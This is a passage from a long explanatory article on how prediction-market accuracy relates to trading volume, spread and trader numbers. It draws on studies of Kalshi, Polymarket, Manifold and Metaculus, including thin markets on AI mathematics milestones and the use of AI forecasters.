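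Scores from the last day also make the market look more accurate than it was earlier. If Lab X has announced nothing by 29 June, Yes is obviously worth very little, so a good score on that date doesn't show whether today's 30-cent price is accurate. Polymarket's million-dollar markets scored worse twelve hours before resolution (0.026) than a day before (0.016), although forecasts normally improve as the outcome gets closer. Small differences between such scores therefore deserve little weight.

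A fairer test compares each market with another forecast of the same event, so that the difficulty is the same for both. Decker (2026) made this comparison in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* and found no systematic tendency for markets with more money to be more accurate.

### The same question every month

Kalshi's inflation contracts also allow a comparison within a single type of question. *Minimum Viable Liquidity*, an essay by a trader who worked for Kalshi's in-house market maker, covers 149 sets of contracts on US inflation figures between June 2021 and January 2026. Each set had several contracts, such as one on whether prices would rise by at least 0.2% in a month. The trader fitted a bell curve to the prices in each set to get a single forecast, then compared it with the official figure.

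The number of contracts traded ranged from 7 to more than 11 million. The median error was 0.093 percentage points, and volume explained less than 1% of the variation in error size. The essay concludes that accuracy barely depends on volume.

The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Most of the error in any one month is luck, so even a factor that mattered a great deal would explain little of the variation. The slope of the fitted line is more informative:

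- Each tenfold rise in volume went with an error about 14% smaller.
- The 95% interval for that effect runs from 33% smaller to 12% larger.
- Over the whole range, from 7 contracts to 11 million, the central estimate implies an error about 60% smaller.

The data are therefore compatible with no effect and with a large one.

The essay also reports that the average error fell from 0.131 points in 2022 to 0.074 in 2025, even though trading collapsed in between. But it acknowledges that inflation became steadier over those years, and so easier to forecast. The standard deviation implied by the prices fell from about 0.18 points to about 0.08, so the average error rose from about 0.7 standard deviations to 0.9. That makes it hard to credit the traders with much improvement.

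The most useful part of the essay is its account of who was trading. In 2022, when inflation was in the news, casual bettors lost money to a few people who had built serious forecasting models, and the casual bettors left. By mid-2024 some sets of contracts drew only 12,000 trades, from perhaps five or ten experts, but the forecasts stayed accurate because the models already existed.

The essay's rule is that someone will correct a price if the expected profit exceeds the cost of working out the answer. The amount of trading a market needs is therefore that cost divided by the gap between the price and the true probability. Suppose a specialist wants $200 for an afternoon spent studying Lab X, and the true chance of release is 40% while the price is 30 cents. The specialist would need to buy 200/0.10 = 2,000 contracts at that price, but the Lab X book has only 250 on sale below 40 cents,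 all at 36. An inflation forecaster can also spread the cost of a forecasting model over many months, whereas Lab X will release model Y only once.

### When liquid markets did worse

In *Is Liquidity Related to Prediction Market Efficiency?*, Tetlock (2007) recorded the order books on the betting exchange TradeSports every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006. The study used single-day contracts on sports matches and on the daily level of stock indices. Tetlock sorted them by spread, depth and volume, then measured the favourite–longshot bias in each group.

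Liquid contracts were no better calibrated. The bias was larger in the more liquid half in five of six comparisons, which covered two types of contract and three measures of liquidity. Among financial contracts with the narrowest spreads, under one point, the bias was more than six points.

Prices in liquid markets were also slower to separate events that would happen from events that would not. This is hard to test because traders may withdraw their orders when they expect news, which would make a thin order book look like a cause of fast price changes. To avoid this problem, Tetlock used changes that TradeSports made to its fees and minimum price step in late 2004, which affected liquidity but not match results. By Tetlock's estimates, if a contract trades at 55 and will eventually pay 100, narrowing its spread from four points to two would be enough to stop it from rising to 60 over the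 next half hour.

Tetlock's explanation is that people who leave offers waiting in the order book often fail to allow for news. When news arrives, better-informed traders take those offers, and the price can't move until the offers are used up. Consistent with this, waiting orders that were filled during eventful periods lost money on average.

Tetlock left out contracts with spreads above ten points, less than $100 of trading or less than $100 of waiting orders, because they had no well-established price. Lab X's 12-cent spread would have excluded it. The results show that a busy market can be less accurate than a moderately busy one, but they provide little evidence about a market with a spread that wide and six months left to run.

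### Elections with more and less money

The 2024 US elections allow a comparison that includes much smaller markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* sets Kalshi's prices in the last weeks of the campaign against those of FiveThirtyEight, a forecaster that relied on polls:

| Contests | Money traded on Kalshi | Kalshi's Brier score | FiveThirtyEight's Brier score |
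|---|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 |
| 56 state and district presidential contests | $47.5 million | 0.041 | 0.053 |
| 19 Senate races | $10.1 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| 24 House races | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 |

Kalshi's advantage over FiveThirtyEight was smaller in races where less money was traded. Its score was 27% better than FiveThirtyEight's in the national race, 4% better in the Senate races and 26% worse in the House races. The House contracts attracted an average of just under $10,000 each, about five times as much as Lab X, and scored hardly better than a forecast of 50% for every race. A trader who used FiveThirtyEight's House forecasts to bet against Kalshi's prices would have gained 58 cents per dollar staked.

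The comparison covers far fewer independent results than it appears to. The national race was a single event. Kalshi and the other large markets gave Donald Trump a 57% to 60% chance, poll-based models gave him 50% or 51%, and he won. Had he lost, the models would have scored better. The House contracts existed for only six days before the election, and the same polling error could have affected many of them. The paper says its sample is too small to separate the effect of thin trading from that of a bad week. It is still the best evidence here that markets with less money in them have less accurate prices, because the market and the model were forecasting the same races.

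Another study of the same election reached a very different conclusion. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes Clinton and Huang's analysis of more than 2,500 political markets. PredictIt, a small exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, was the most accurate platform. The share of markets that predicted the outcome better than chance was 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, the largest platform.

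That measure has a problem similar to the one with raw Brier scores. If prices are perfectly calibrated, a 60-cent price is on the right side of 50% only 60% of the time, and a 95-cent price 95% of the time. A platform with closer contests therefore looks worse even if its prices are just as good. A critic quoted by DL News made a related objection, that the test should be calibration. In the national race, where all the platforms priced the same question, PredictIt's Brier score was 0.219, worse than Kalshi's.

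### Markets that last for months

The link between money and accuracy is clearest in markets that stay open a long time. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) started with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026. Its author, who runs a company that makes AI forecasters, removed categories with no obvious public value, such as most sports betting, and measured the accuracy of the remaining markets 7, 30 and 90 days before they resolved.

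On both platforms, among markets that lasted at least 90 days (about a quarter of the sample), those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter markets, there was no statistically significant relationship between trading volume and accuracy. The author suggests that the busiest short markets may be on entertaining topics that attract less informed bettors, and that experts need time to move in. High volume may also come from a few people betting thousands of dollars each rather than from a large crowd.

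The Lab X contract has six months left to run, so it belongs to the group in which volume helped. One likely reason is that prices have more room to improve when the outcome is far off. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analyzed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on the two platforms and found that prices were generally too close to 50% a month or more before resolution.

Le measured this by fitting a line between the log-odds of the price and the log-odds of the outcome:

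log-odds of Yes = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the price

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, prices match frequencies. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so prices below 50 cents are too high and prices above 50 cents are too low. If *b* is below 1, prices are too extreme. For political contracts on Kalshi with more than a month left, *b* was 1.73. A 30-cent price has log-odds of −0.85, and multiplying by 1.73 gives −1.47, which is a probability of 19%.

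The same calculation for each topic shows what a 30-cent price on Kalshi has meant at different distances from the outcome, leaving out *a*:

| Topic | Under an hour left | Two days to a week left | More than a month left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 24% | 17% | 19% |
| Sports | 28% | 29% | 19% |
| Cryptocurrency | 30% | 28% | 24% |
| Weather | 36% | 27% | 24% |
| Finance | 31% | 29% | 27% |
| Entertainment | 33% | 29% | 31% |

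Averages over all topics hide these differences. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) covers 1.2 billion Polymarket trades and reports that contracts priced between 20 and 30 cents were overpriced by only 0.3 cents on average. Someone who applied that figure to a political contract with months to run could misjudge its probability by ten percentage points.

Good calibration and a good Brier score don't always go together, either. Of Le's six topics, politics had the worst calibration by far but also the best Brier score, 0.119. Political prices separated likely events from unlikely ones well, even though they were too close to 50%.

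Lab X doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. With more than a month left, a 30-cent price has corresponded to a probability of anywhere from 19% to 31%, depending on the topic. Le's model predicted poorly on topics it had not seen, so there is no safe way to estimate a figure for AI releases from the other rows. Those rows are also uncertain, because Le attributed about half of the variation in *b* to estimation noise after allowing for many trades concerning the same event.

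Le also found that in Kalshi's political markets, *b* was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. A 30-cent price therefore meant a probability of about 27% in the single-contract trades and 19% in the large ones. Prices were less accurate in large trades than in small ones, the opposite of what one would expect if large bettors knew more. The pattern did not appear in other topics, and on Polymarket it was too uncertain to rely on.

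### Money that arrives by luck

People choose which markets to bet on, so the busy and quiet markets in all these comparisons differ in more than the amount of money. Decker dealt with this by finding money that arrived by chance. Suppose two Polymarket traders bet on opposite sides of an election at even odds. One also trades contracts on New York's weather, and the other on a basketball team. Whoever wins the election bet has more to spend, and tends to spend it on the kinds of market they already trade. If the weather trader wins, extra money flows into the weather contracts for reasons unrelated to how easy the weather is to forecast.

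Decker redrew the outcomes of the original bets many times, calculated how much extra money each market would have received on average, and subtracted that average from the actual amount to isolate the part due to luck rather than habit. This chance portion had no effect on accuracy in the short run, because it did not change prices.

Decker's result seems compatible with Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, in which a bet worth less than $2 was still affecting prices 60 days later. Rasooly and Rozzi deliberately pushed prices in one direction, in markets where few people were watching. A trader with a windfall has no particular reason to push the price either way, and may make the same kind of bets with larger sums. Decker's result also comes from traders active enough to hold positions in several markets, so it probably describes busy markets better than ones like Lab X.

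Decker leaves open the possibility that more money improves accuracy in the long run. Traders may invest in better forecasts if they expect a market to be large, an effect that a sudden windfall can't reveal. The history of the inflation contracts supports this idea, since casual bettors' losses in 2022 paid for the models that kept prices accurate after those bettors left.

### Trades that add no information

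Some of the recorded money is not at risk. In wash trading, a person or group trades the same contracts between its own accounts to inflate volume. Two accounts that pass 100 Lab X contracts back and forth 20 times at 30 cents add $600 to the total without taking any position. Until Polymarket introduced fees in 2026, wash trading there cost almost nothing.

*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for groups of accounts that traded almost entirely with one another. According to Coin360, the researchers estimated that wash trading made up about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over three years, peaking near 60% of weekly volume in December 2024. One of the researchers, Yash Kanoria, told Fortune (2025) that such trading adds neither liquidity nor information. The researchers present the figures as estimates because some honest strategies, including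 automated market making, look similar.

Qin and Yang used a different test, which searches for chains of up to five trades that end at the account where they began. By this measure, the median market in every category had no wash trading. Both results can be right if wash trading is concentrated in a minority of markets. Qin and Yang also found that much of Polymarket's volume is counted twice in the public records, which list the platform's own routing accounts as traders. Removing those entries cuts the total from $60.9 billion to $28.6 billion.

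Because of errors like these, some markets in the busy group aren't really busy, which makes any comparison between volume and accuracy less clear. This may partly explain the weak relationship in the studies above.

Even in real-money markets, most of the money comes from people who add little to the accuracy of the price. The Jerusalem Post describes a paper by Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung on 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and about $13.8 billion in trading between 2023 and 2025. About 3% of the accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer, and they tended to react to news first. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* reports that the researchers identified these accounts by comparing each account's trades with what random trading would have produced. Only 44% of the accounts that counted as skilled in one period still did in another, so some of the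 3% were probably lucky.

Trading was similarly concentrated in Kalshi's 2024 election data. Traders who made more than 5,000 trades supplied 79% of the volume and earned the highest returns of any group. People who traded only once earned the lowest returns, and their views hardly affected the price.

People can also bet money on subjects they know little about. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) note in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* that people who bet on epidemics seldom have any training in the subject. Asterisk describes an early Kalshi contract on whether weekly COVID-19 cases in Germany would exceed 35,000. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the contract traded at 3 cents, and it later resolved Yes. Kalshi's COVID markets from that period averaged about $8,000 in trading.

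If knowledge matters more than money, markets where nobody can lose money should be able to compete with real-money markets. Hypermind's traders play for prizes and don't stake their own cash. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports a skill score of 45.6% across 1,141 markets over 12 years, but the report is Hypermind's own, and the platforms list different questions. An article in Asterisk set out to compare real-money markets with Manifold and Metaculus but found too few questions in common. The evidence doesn't show either that real money is necessary or that play money is just as good.

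### What volume, traders, spread and recent trading tell a reader

Volume shows how much people have already bet, which can be very different from how much traders now have reason to bet. On a question that lasts for months, higher volume is a mild reason to trust the price. The House race results suggest a rough rule that, for contracts with less than about $10,000 in trading, readers should give a good outside forecast, if one exists, at least as much weight as the price.

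The number of traders matters mainly because it affects the chance that somebody in the market knows what they are doing. If 3.1% of accounts are skilled, LeCompte's figure, and accounts joined markets at random, then the chance of finding at least one skilled account would be:

- 31% among 12 traders
- 79% among 50 traders
- 96% among 100 traders

Skilled traders don't join markets at random. They trade more often, which raises the odds that any given market has one, but they have little reason to join a market that offers a $10 profit. One person can also open several accounts, so twelve accounts may belong to fewer than twelve people.

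A wide spread is a good reason to doubt the exact price, but it says little about whether the forecast is right. Among 1,019 resolved Polymarket markets, Qin and Yang found that each extra cent of spread was associated with a Brier score about 0.04 lower (lower is better), and that the number of trades made no difference. They suggest that wide spreads put off casual bettors and leave the pricing to specialists, but they did not identify any specialists, so this is a guess. The typical spread in their data was around a cent or two, so the result doesn't show that a 12-cent spread is a good sign.

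Recent trading shows that somebody has looked at the price lately, and it was the only characteristic that clearly predicted faster recovery in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment. The direction of the trading is much less informative. Qin and Yang found that large early bets, of at least $100 and in the top tenth for their market, were on the right side 52.3% of the time, against 50.2% for all trades. Runs of three or more large bets in the same direction did no better than the average trade. Markets where most of the trading was on one side also had worse Brier scores, although Qin and Yang could measure this in only three of their eight categories.

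For Lab X, a burst of buying that raises the price from 30 to 36 cents is therefore weak evidence that the release has become more likely. The date of the last trade is more useful, because a reader can compare it with the date of the last real news about the lab. If the news came later, the price probably doesn't reflect it.

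## The record of low-volume AI questions

Most of the money bet on AI goes into contracts on which company's model will top a ranking by a certain date. The Asterisk analysis counted "some dozens" of AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket up to early March 2026, with about $25 million traded in total. Markets on risks such as wars and bank failures had drawn $3.8 billion.

$25 million spread over fifty markets would average $500,000 each, so the ranking contracts are not thin by Lab X's standard. But many of them cover only a week, and the author doubts that anyone choosing an AI supplier or drafting a law would learn much from them. The thin markets are on questions with later deadlines, such as what AI will be able to do in a few years.

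### How few people trade the longer questions

Trading on the same question can drop sharply from one year to the next. In 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, lists 929 traders and $1 million of trading for that contract. By June 2026, it listed 99 traders and $6,000 for the 2026 version, or about $60 per trader.

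In April, Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* contract showed Yes at 78 cents after a day with $1.82 in trading. In May, according to Struct, a trader spent $20 on Yes and pushed the last traded price from 71 cents to 83. Four days later, after a few more dollars of trading, the price was 60 cents.

Play-money questions attract similar numbers of traders. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) rebuilt the order records of almost 17,000 Manifold markets. The median market on an outside event had 12 traders besides its creator, the same number as Lab X. A Manifold question about whether AI would solve any of 129 listed mathematical conjectures had 24 traders as of April 2026.

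Long-dated questions on Metaculus can be just as thin. By June 2026, only 17 people had entered a forecast on *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). The question concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

### How AI questions have scored

The largest set of scores on AI questions comes from *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an online analysis from August 2026. Its author collected Manifold's resolved yes-or-no markets and dropped those that lasted under a week or had fewer than three traders, which removed about a third. The analysis gives each topic tag a skill score at three points in a market's life:

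| Tag | Markets | Resolved Yes | Three days after opening | Midway | Three days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai | 4,215 | 32% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| technical-ai-timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| ai-safety | 464 | 24% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| openai | 1,314 | 34% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| mathematics | 400 | 35% | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
| politics | 6,584 | 35% | 0.227 | 0.375 | 0.670 |

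New AI markets were less informative than new political ones, but the two were almost level in the last few days before resolution. For markets tagged "ai", always forecasting 32% gives a Brier score of 0.217, compared with 0.181 for prices three days after opening and 0.079 for prices three days before resolution.

If the early prices were well calibrated, a skill score of 0.165 means they were typically about 19 percentage points from the base rate. The same calculation gives 11 points for mathematics. A price of 45% on a new mathematics market therefore added little information beyond the fact that about a third of such questions resolve Yes.

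Prices across all topics were also too high on average, by about 8 points early on, 6 points midway and 1 point near the end. Part of the reason is Manifold's default opening price of 50%. Chen and colleagues found that creators kept this default for 90% to 95% of markets on outside events, but only 40% to 42% of those markets resolved Yes. One unusual tag, with 6,082 markets on New Year's resolutions, also contributed because only 16% of them resolved Yes.

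An AI question at the default price is therefore about 18 points above the tag's base rate. Without any trading, such questions would have a skill score of 1 − 0.25/0.217 = −0.15. Early traders raised the score to 0.165, but a market they have not yet reached still shows the default price, which looks like a forecast.

The analysis also sorted markets by trading volume and by how long they lasted. Accuracy improved with volume up to about 10,000 units of play money, and most of the improvement came from the first 1,000. At low volume the skill score was close to zero. Three days after opening, prices in markets that went on to last a year gave almost no information beyond the base rate, and the thinly traded ones were often less accurate than the base rate.

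A reader then pointed out that the author had selected markets using facts known only later. On the third day, nobody knows how many traders a market will attract or how long it will last. The second fact matters a great deal for "by a certain date" questions, because Yes can come early and No has to wait for the deadline. Take 100 contracts like Lab X, all priced at 30 cents with six months to run:

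1. Thirty resolve Yes, five in each month. The prices are perfectly calibrated.
2. Among contracts that last more than five months, 70 resolve No and 5 resolve Yes, a base rate of 7%.
3. In that group, the 30-cent price has a Brier score of 0.117, and always forecasting 7% scores 0.062.
4. The skill score is 1 − 0.117/0.062, or about −0.9.

Good prices score badly here because they are compared with a base rate calculated using how long each contract lasted. This may explain much of why new, long-dated markets score poorly. The early scores by tag are more reliable because they group markets by topic, although the filters affect them too. The scores for three days before resolution are too favorable because a reader rarely knows that an early Yes is three days away.

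The author tried to fix the analysis, found that Manifold overwrites a market's planned closing date when the market resolves early, and returned the post to draft status. The author does not seem to have published a corrected version.

Metaculus reviewed its AI questions in 2023 after a critic called its performance on them "near chance". The critic cited a Brier score of 0.237 on a subset of them, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, the median forecast scored 0.207, and a version that gave more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.182.

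The 50% comparison is lenient. If the questions had resolved Yes 32% of the time, as on Manifold, the base rate would have scored 0.217, and the skill scores would be only 0.05 and 0.16. Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd on the same questions, and the simulated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Sixty-four questions are too few to distinguish a good crowd from a mediocre one, even with more than 160 forecasts on each.

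The crowd did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Metaculus scored these with a version of the Brier score that covers the whole forecast range. The median forecast scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread the probability evenly.

### Mathematics in 2026

Results in mathematics came years before most forecasters expected them. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled one of the Millennium problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can fail, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

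Three Manifold questions had these forecasts beforehand:

- Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% in July 2025, with 173 traders.
- A question on whether an AI program would settle the Riemann hypothesis before 2035 stood at 42% in June 2026, with 85 forecasters, according to CoinRithm, a site that republishes market prices.
- The question on 129 conjectures, with the Riemann hypothesis among them, gave 29% for a solution before 2027 in April 2026. By June it had fallen to 21%, as CoinRithm's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* shows.

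One proof in November satisfied the titles of all three questions, which were priced at 31%, 42% and 21%. If the questions were independent, the chance of all three events would be less than 3%, and the outcome would be strong evidence against the prices. Because the questions were related, that chance could have been as high as 21% if the prices were right, so well-calibrated forecasters could see a failure like this about one time in five. One surprise that affects many related questions is therefore weak evidence against any single price, and a hundred good results on related questions would be weak evidence in favour for the same reason.

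The direction in which forecasts moved is harder to excuse. In January 2025, the median date on the Metaculus question about Millennium problems was December 2033, from 14 forecasters. By June 2026, it was December 2035, from 17 forecasters. Over the same period, the probability they gave to a solution before 2030 fell from 39% to 27%.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, looked at a separate Metaculus question on that problem alone. The forecast date was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had moved up only to 2035 just before the proof. Mowshowitz adds that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the date they expected by then was probably somewhat earlier. A crowd forecast can be out of date in the same way as the price of a last trade.

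Questions with short deadlines or narrow conditions did better. In late 2024, 73 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* put the chance at 1% by the end of June 2025, and no AI system solved one by then. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 5% in December 2025 and 3% in April 2026. Anthropic's proof came first, so the low price was correct for that question, but it would have badly misled a reader who took it as a sign that no AI company was close.

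Prices also jumped on questions that the news did not directly answer. Kalshi has contracts on when mathematicians will settle P versus NP, the problem of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. In the week of the Riemann proof, the price for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. A move from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, so traders were treating the Riemann proof as 19 times more likely if P versus NP is settled before 2028 than if it isn't.

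Mowshowitz thinks 5% had been too low and the jump too large. The new prices were also inconsistent with one another. They implied a 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days. At that rate, the chance of an answer before 2028 would be 85%, but the market price for that deadline was only a little over 50%. Comparing prices for neighbouring deadlines takes a minute and requires no opinion on the mathematics.

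### When the wording decides the outcome

The price of an event contract is the chance that somebody will declare it a Yes. For most purposes it helps to split this into two parts:

price ≈ chance of the event × chance that the event counts under the rules

If Lab X releases model Y to a few hundred testers in June, the release might not count under the market's rules. A price of 30 cents is consistent with a 40% chance of some kind of release and a 75% chance that it counts, or with a 30% chance of a release that would certainly count.

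The 2025 Olympiad contract shows how far a market price can be from the probability that AI has a given capability. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* recounts OpenAI's July 2025 announcement that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the contest's problems. But the contract's rules named the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad as the sources for the result, and the last trades listed on Struct have Yes at a tenth of a cent. A reader who took that price as the chance that AI could do olympiad mathematics would have been almost completely wrong.

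Even with a clear source, a medal is a poor measure of an AI's ability. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the score needed for gold depends only on how the human contestants do. An AI that is no worse than before could miss gold in a year when the problems happen to suit people.

The Clay prize has a similar gap. Kalshi's contract on the next Millennium Prize pays only if the institute officially announces an award. In June 2026, prices on Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* were:

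| Award before | Price | Chance in the final year, if no award earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | |
| 2028 | 13% | 10% |
| 2029 | 33% | 23% |
| 2030 | 38% | 7% |

Someone who knew in June that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis that autumn would still have had little reason to buy the 3-cent contract. After the proof, the Clay Institute held back the $1 million because mathematicians must understand a proof and broadly accept it, and a computer's check does not show either, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). The contract's rules also exclude disproofs and counterexamples, so the Navier–Stokes result might not count even if the institute pays for it.

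Oddly, the third column of the table also makes an award in 2028 look about three times as likely as one in 2029. Traders may have been guessing at the institute's procedures, or nobody may have bothered to make the prices agree.

User-written questions can have stranger resolution rules. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* agreed, when a trader asked, that a model reciting a human's proof from memory would count as Yes. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* had 16 traders, and its rules called for peer review and a prestigious journal. It had separate answers for an AI working mostly alone and for a collaboration with substantial contributions from both sides. Alpöge wrote of guiding the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and two careful people could put that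 in different categories.

That market's "no proof" answer stood at 75% in February 2026, but the whole market resolves N/A if there is no proof, and on Manifold that cancels the bets and returns the stakes. People who bought "no proof" could lose if they were wrong but could not win if they were right, so the 75% can't sensibly be read as a probability.

It also matters who decides how a question resolves. *Mantic Monday* explains that a Kalshi employee judges whether the rules are satisfied, while Polymarket leaves disputes to a vote among holders of the cryptocurrency UMA, who lose money if they vote with the minority. Voters therefore have a reason to guess how others will vote. The finance researcher Richard Borghesi warns in Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* that a science market may reflect only short-term mood or "the way a contract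 happens to be written".

### Rankings that depend on votes

Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI model use the ranking from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Asterisk reports that AI experts do not regard this ranking as a credible measure of quality. The contracts can still be accurate forecasts, but only of Arena's ranking.

The top two models in the ranking can be almost tied, so a small change in the votes can decide the outcome. FutureSearch, the forecasting company whose head wrote the Asterisk analysis, examined a set of these contracts in February 2026. It put Elon Musk's xAI at 1,502 rating points, three behind the leader, and found that the leader had changed 8 to 12 times a year.

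FutureSearch's AI forecaster gave higher probabilities than Kalshi that xAI and OpenAI would each have a top-ranked model at some point in 2026. The forecast for xAI was 78%, compared with a Kalshi price of 50%, and the forecast for OpenAI was 85%, compared with a price of 59%. These were two of the four largest disagreements among 153 questions.

Much of the xAI gap depended on how the contract's rules were read. An xAI model had apparently held first place in January, and one of the AI's forecasts gave a 60% chance that this already satisfied the contract. Given that 60%, the 78% requires only a 45% chance that xAI would regain the lead if January did not count, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.78. Kalshi's price was below FutureSearch's 60% chance that the question was already settled. Either the traders read the rules differently or they had not checked.

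### People who already know

AI companies decide their own launch dates, and their staff know about results before the public does. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge dated the last step of the work to 16 November, four days before the announcement. During those days, a handful of people could be nearly certain that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, while everybody else had reason to think the chance was tiny.

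Claude took an outsider's view when someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Reviewing its errors afterwards, it found that the largest was not treating the question as evidence, since people seldom ask about a proof within 40 days unless they have heard something. A new market on an oddly specific event with a near deadline is evidence for the same reason.

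Insiders trade on technology questions. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket account that got 22 of 23 questions about Google's search rankings right and made $1 million. Alexander concludes that the trader was almost certainly a Google insider. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes prediction markets' attempts to stop such trading.

Alexander argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who read the prices, because it makes them more accurate. This argument is stronger for large markets. On the Lab X book, someone certain of the release could buy every Yes contract on offer for $500 and make $650. An employee might reasonably decide not to risk a job for that, and not to trade. One economist made the same point about a press briefing that ended seconds before it would have changed the outcome of a Kalshi contract. He thought the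 press secretary could have won only about $4,000 on the contract.

Chen and colleagues compared markets on outside events with markets people created about their own goals, such as finishing a thesis. The comparison gives some idea of how prices behave when one person knows most of the answer. In the personal markets, the creators' orders supplied 38% of the movement towards the right answer, against 9% in the others, and most of that correction came late. Staff at AI labs have the same advantage over outsiders, but their employers may forbid them to trade, in which case prices may not correct until the announcement.

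### AI forecasters in thin markets

In Chen and colleagues' data, programs placed roughly one in six purchases on outside-event markets, excluding the creators' own purchases. The stronger programs are language models that search the news, weigh arguments on both sides and produce a probability. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put them about level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

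Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken the easy profits and similar systems were competing for the rest. That suggests AI systems have corrected many small pricing errors on Kalshi, though the article does not say which contracts the profits came from.

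Cheap research changes the arithmetic of thin markets. Under the rule described earlier, a specialist who charges $200 needs 2,000 contracts to profit from a ten-cent error. FutureSearch puts its cost at about 60 cents a question, which takes six contracts to recover, and a single forecast through its public service cost Alexander $8. On Lab X, suppose the AI is right that the chance is 40%:

- Buying the 250 contracts at 36 cents costs $90 and earns $10 on average.
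- Tying up $90 for six months at 5% a year costs $2.25.
- With an $8 forecast, the trade loses 25 cents. With a 60-cent forecast, it makes about $7.

An AI trader could therefore have a reason to correct a market that no human specialist would touch. The gain is still tiny, and fees or a dispute over the rules could wipe it out. A professional trader commenting on Astral Codex Ten argued that costs like these stop faster or smarter traders from closing the gap in markets with a bid of 20 and an ask of 80. The trader said the forecast in such markets lies somewhere between the two prices and nobody knows where.

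FutureSearch's published system would skip most thinly traded AI questions because it ranks Kalshi's events by volume and researches those with the most trading. It also drops questions that insiders could answer, which would exclude a contract on a company's undisclosed launch date.

It is still unclear whether AI forecasts improve on thin prices, because the clearest test used liquid markets. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report from the investment firm Bridgewater, found that its system did worse than the market price on liquid contracts, but that combining the two did better than the price alone, so the system's forecasts must have contained information that the price lacked. Thin prices should be easier to improve because fewer people have corrected them, but the report did not test that.

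AI systems may also share one another's mistakes. FutureSearch takes the median of three forecasts, two of which come from the same model, and several competing systems build on the same few models. When Alexander asked two AI systems about the chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040, they answered 7% and 8.8%. This agreement is less encouraging if both learned from the same texts. If a dozen programs all gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance, the market would look deep and its price settled, even if the programs shared a mistake. AI systems may be weakest on the future of AI, where Alexander notes that AI experts have sometimes forecast better than superforecasters.

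## Bootstrap intervals for crowd forecasts and thin markets

Suppose the twelve Lab X traders give these chances of a release: 5, 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 30, 35, 40, 55 and 75%. The mean is 30%. If twelve other people had found the market instead, the mean would have been different. The bootstrap estimates how different, using only these twelve forecasts. It treats them as a small copy of the forecasts of everyone who might have traded, and a computer draws new crowds from that copy.

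### New crowds from the same twelve people

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw twelve forecasts at random from the list, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some come up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate the mean of the draw.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Sort the means and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

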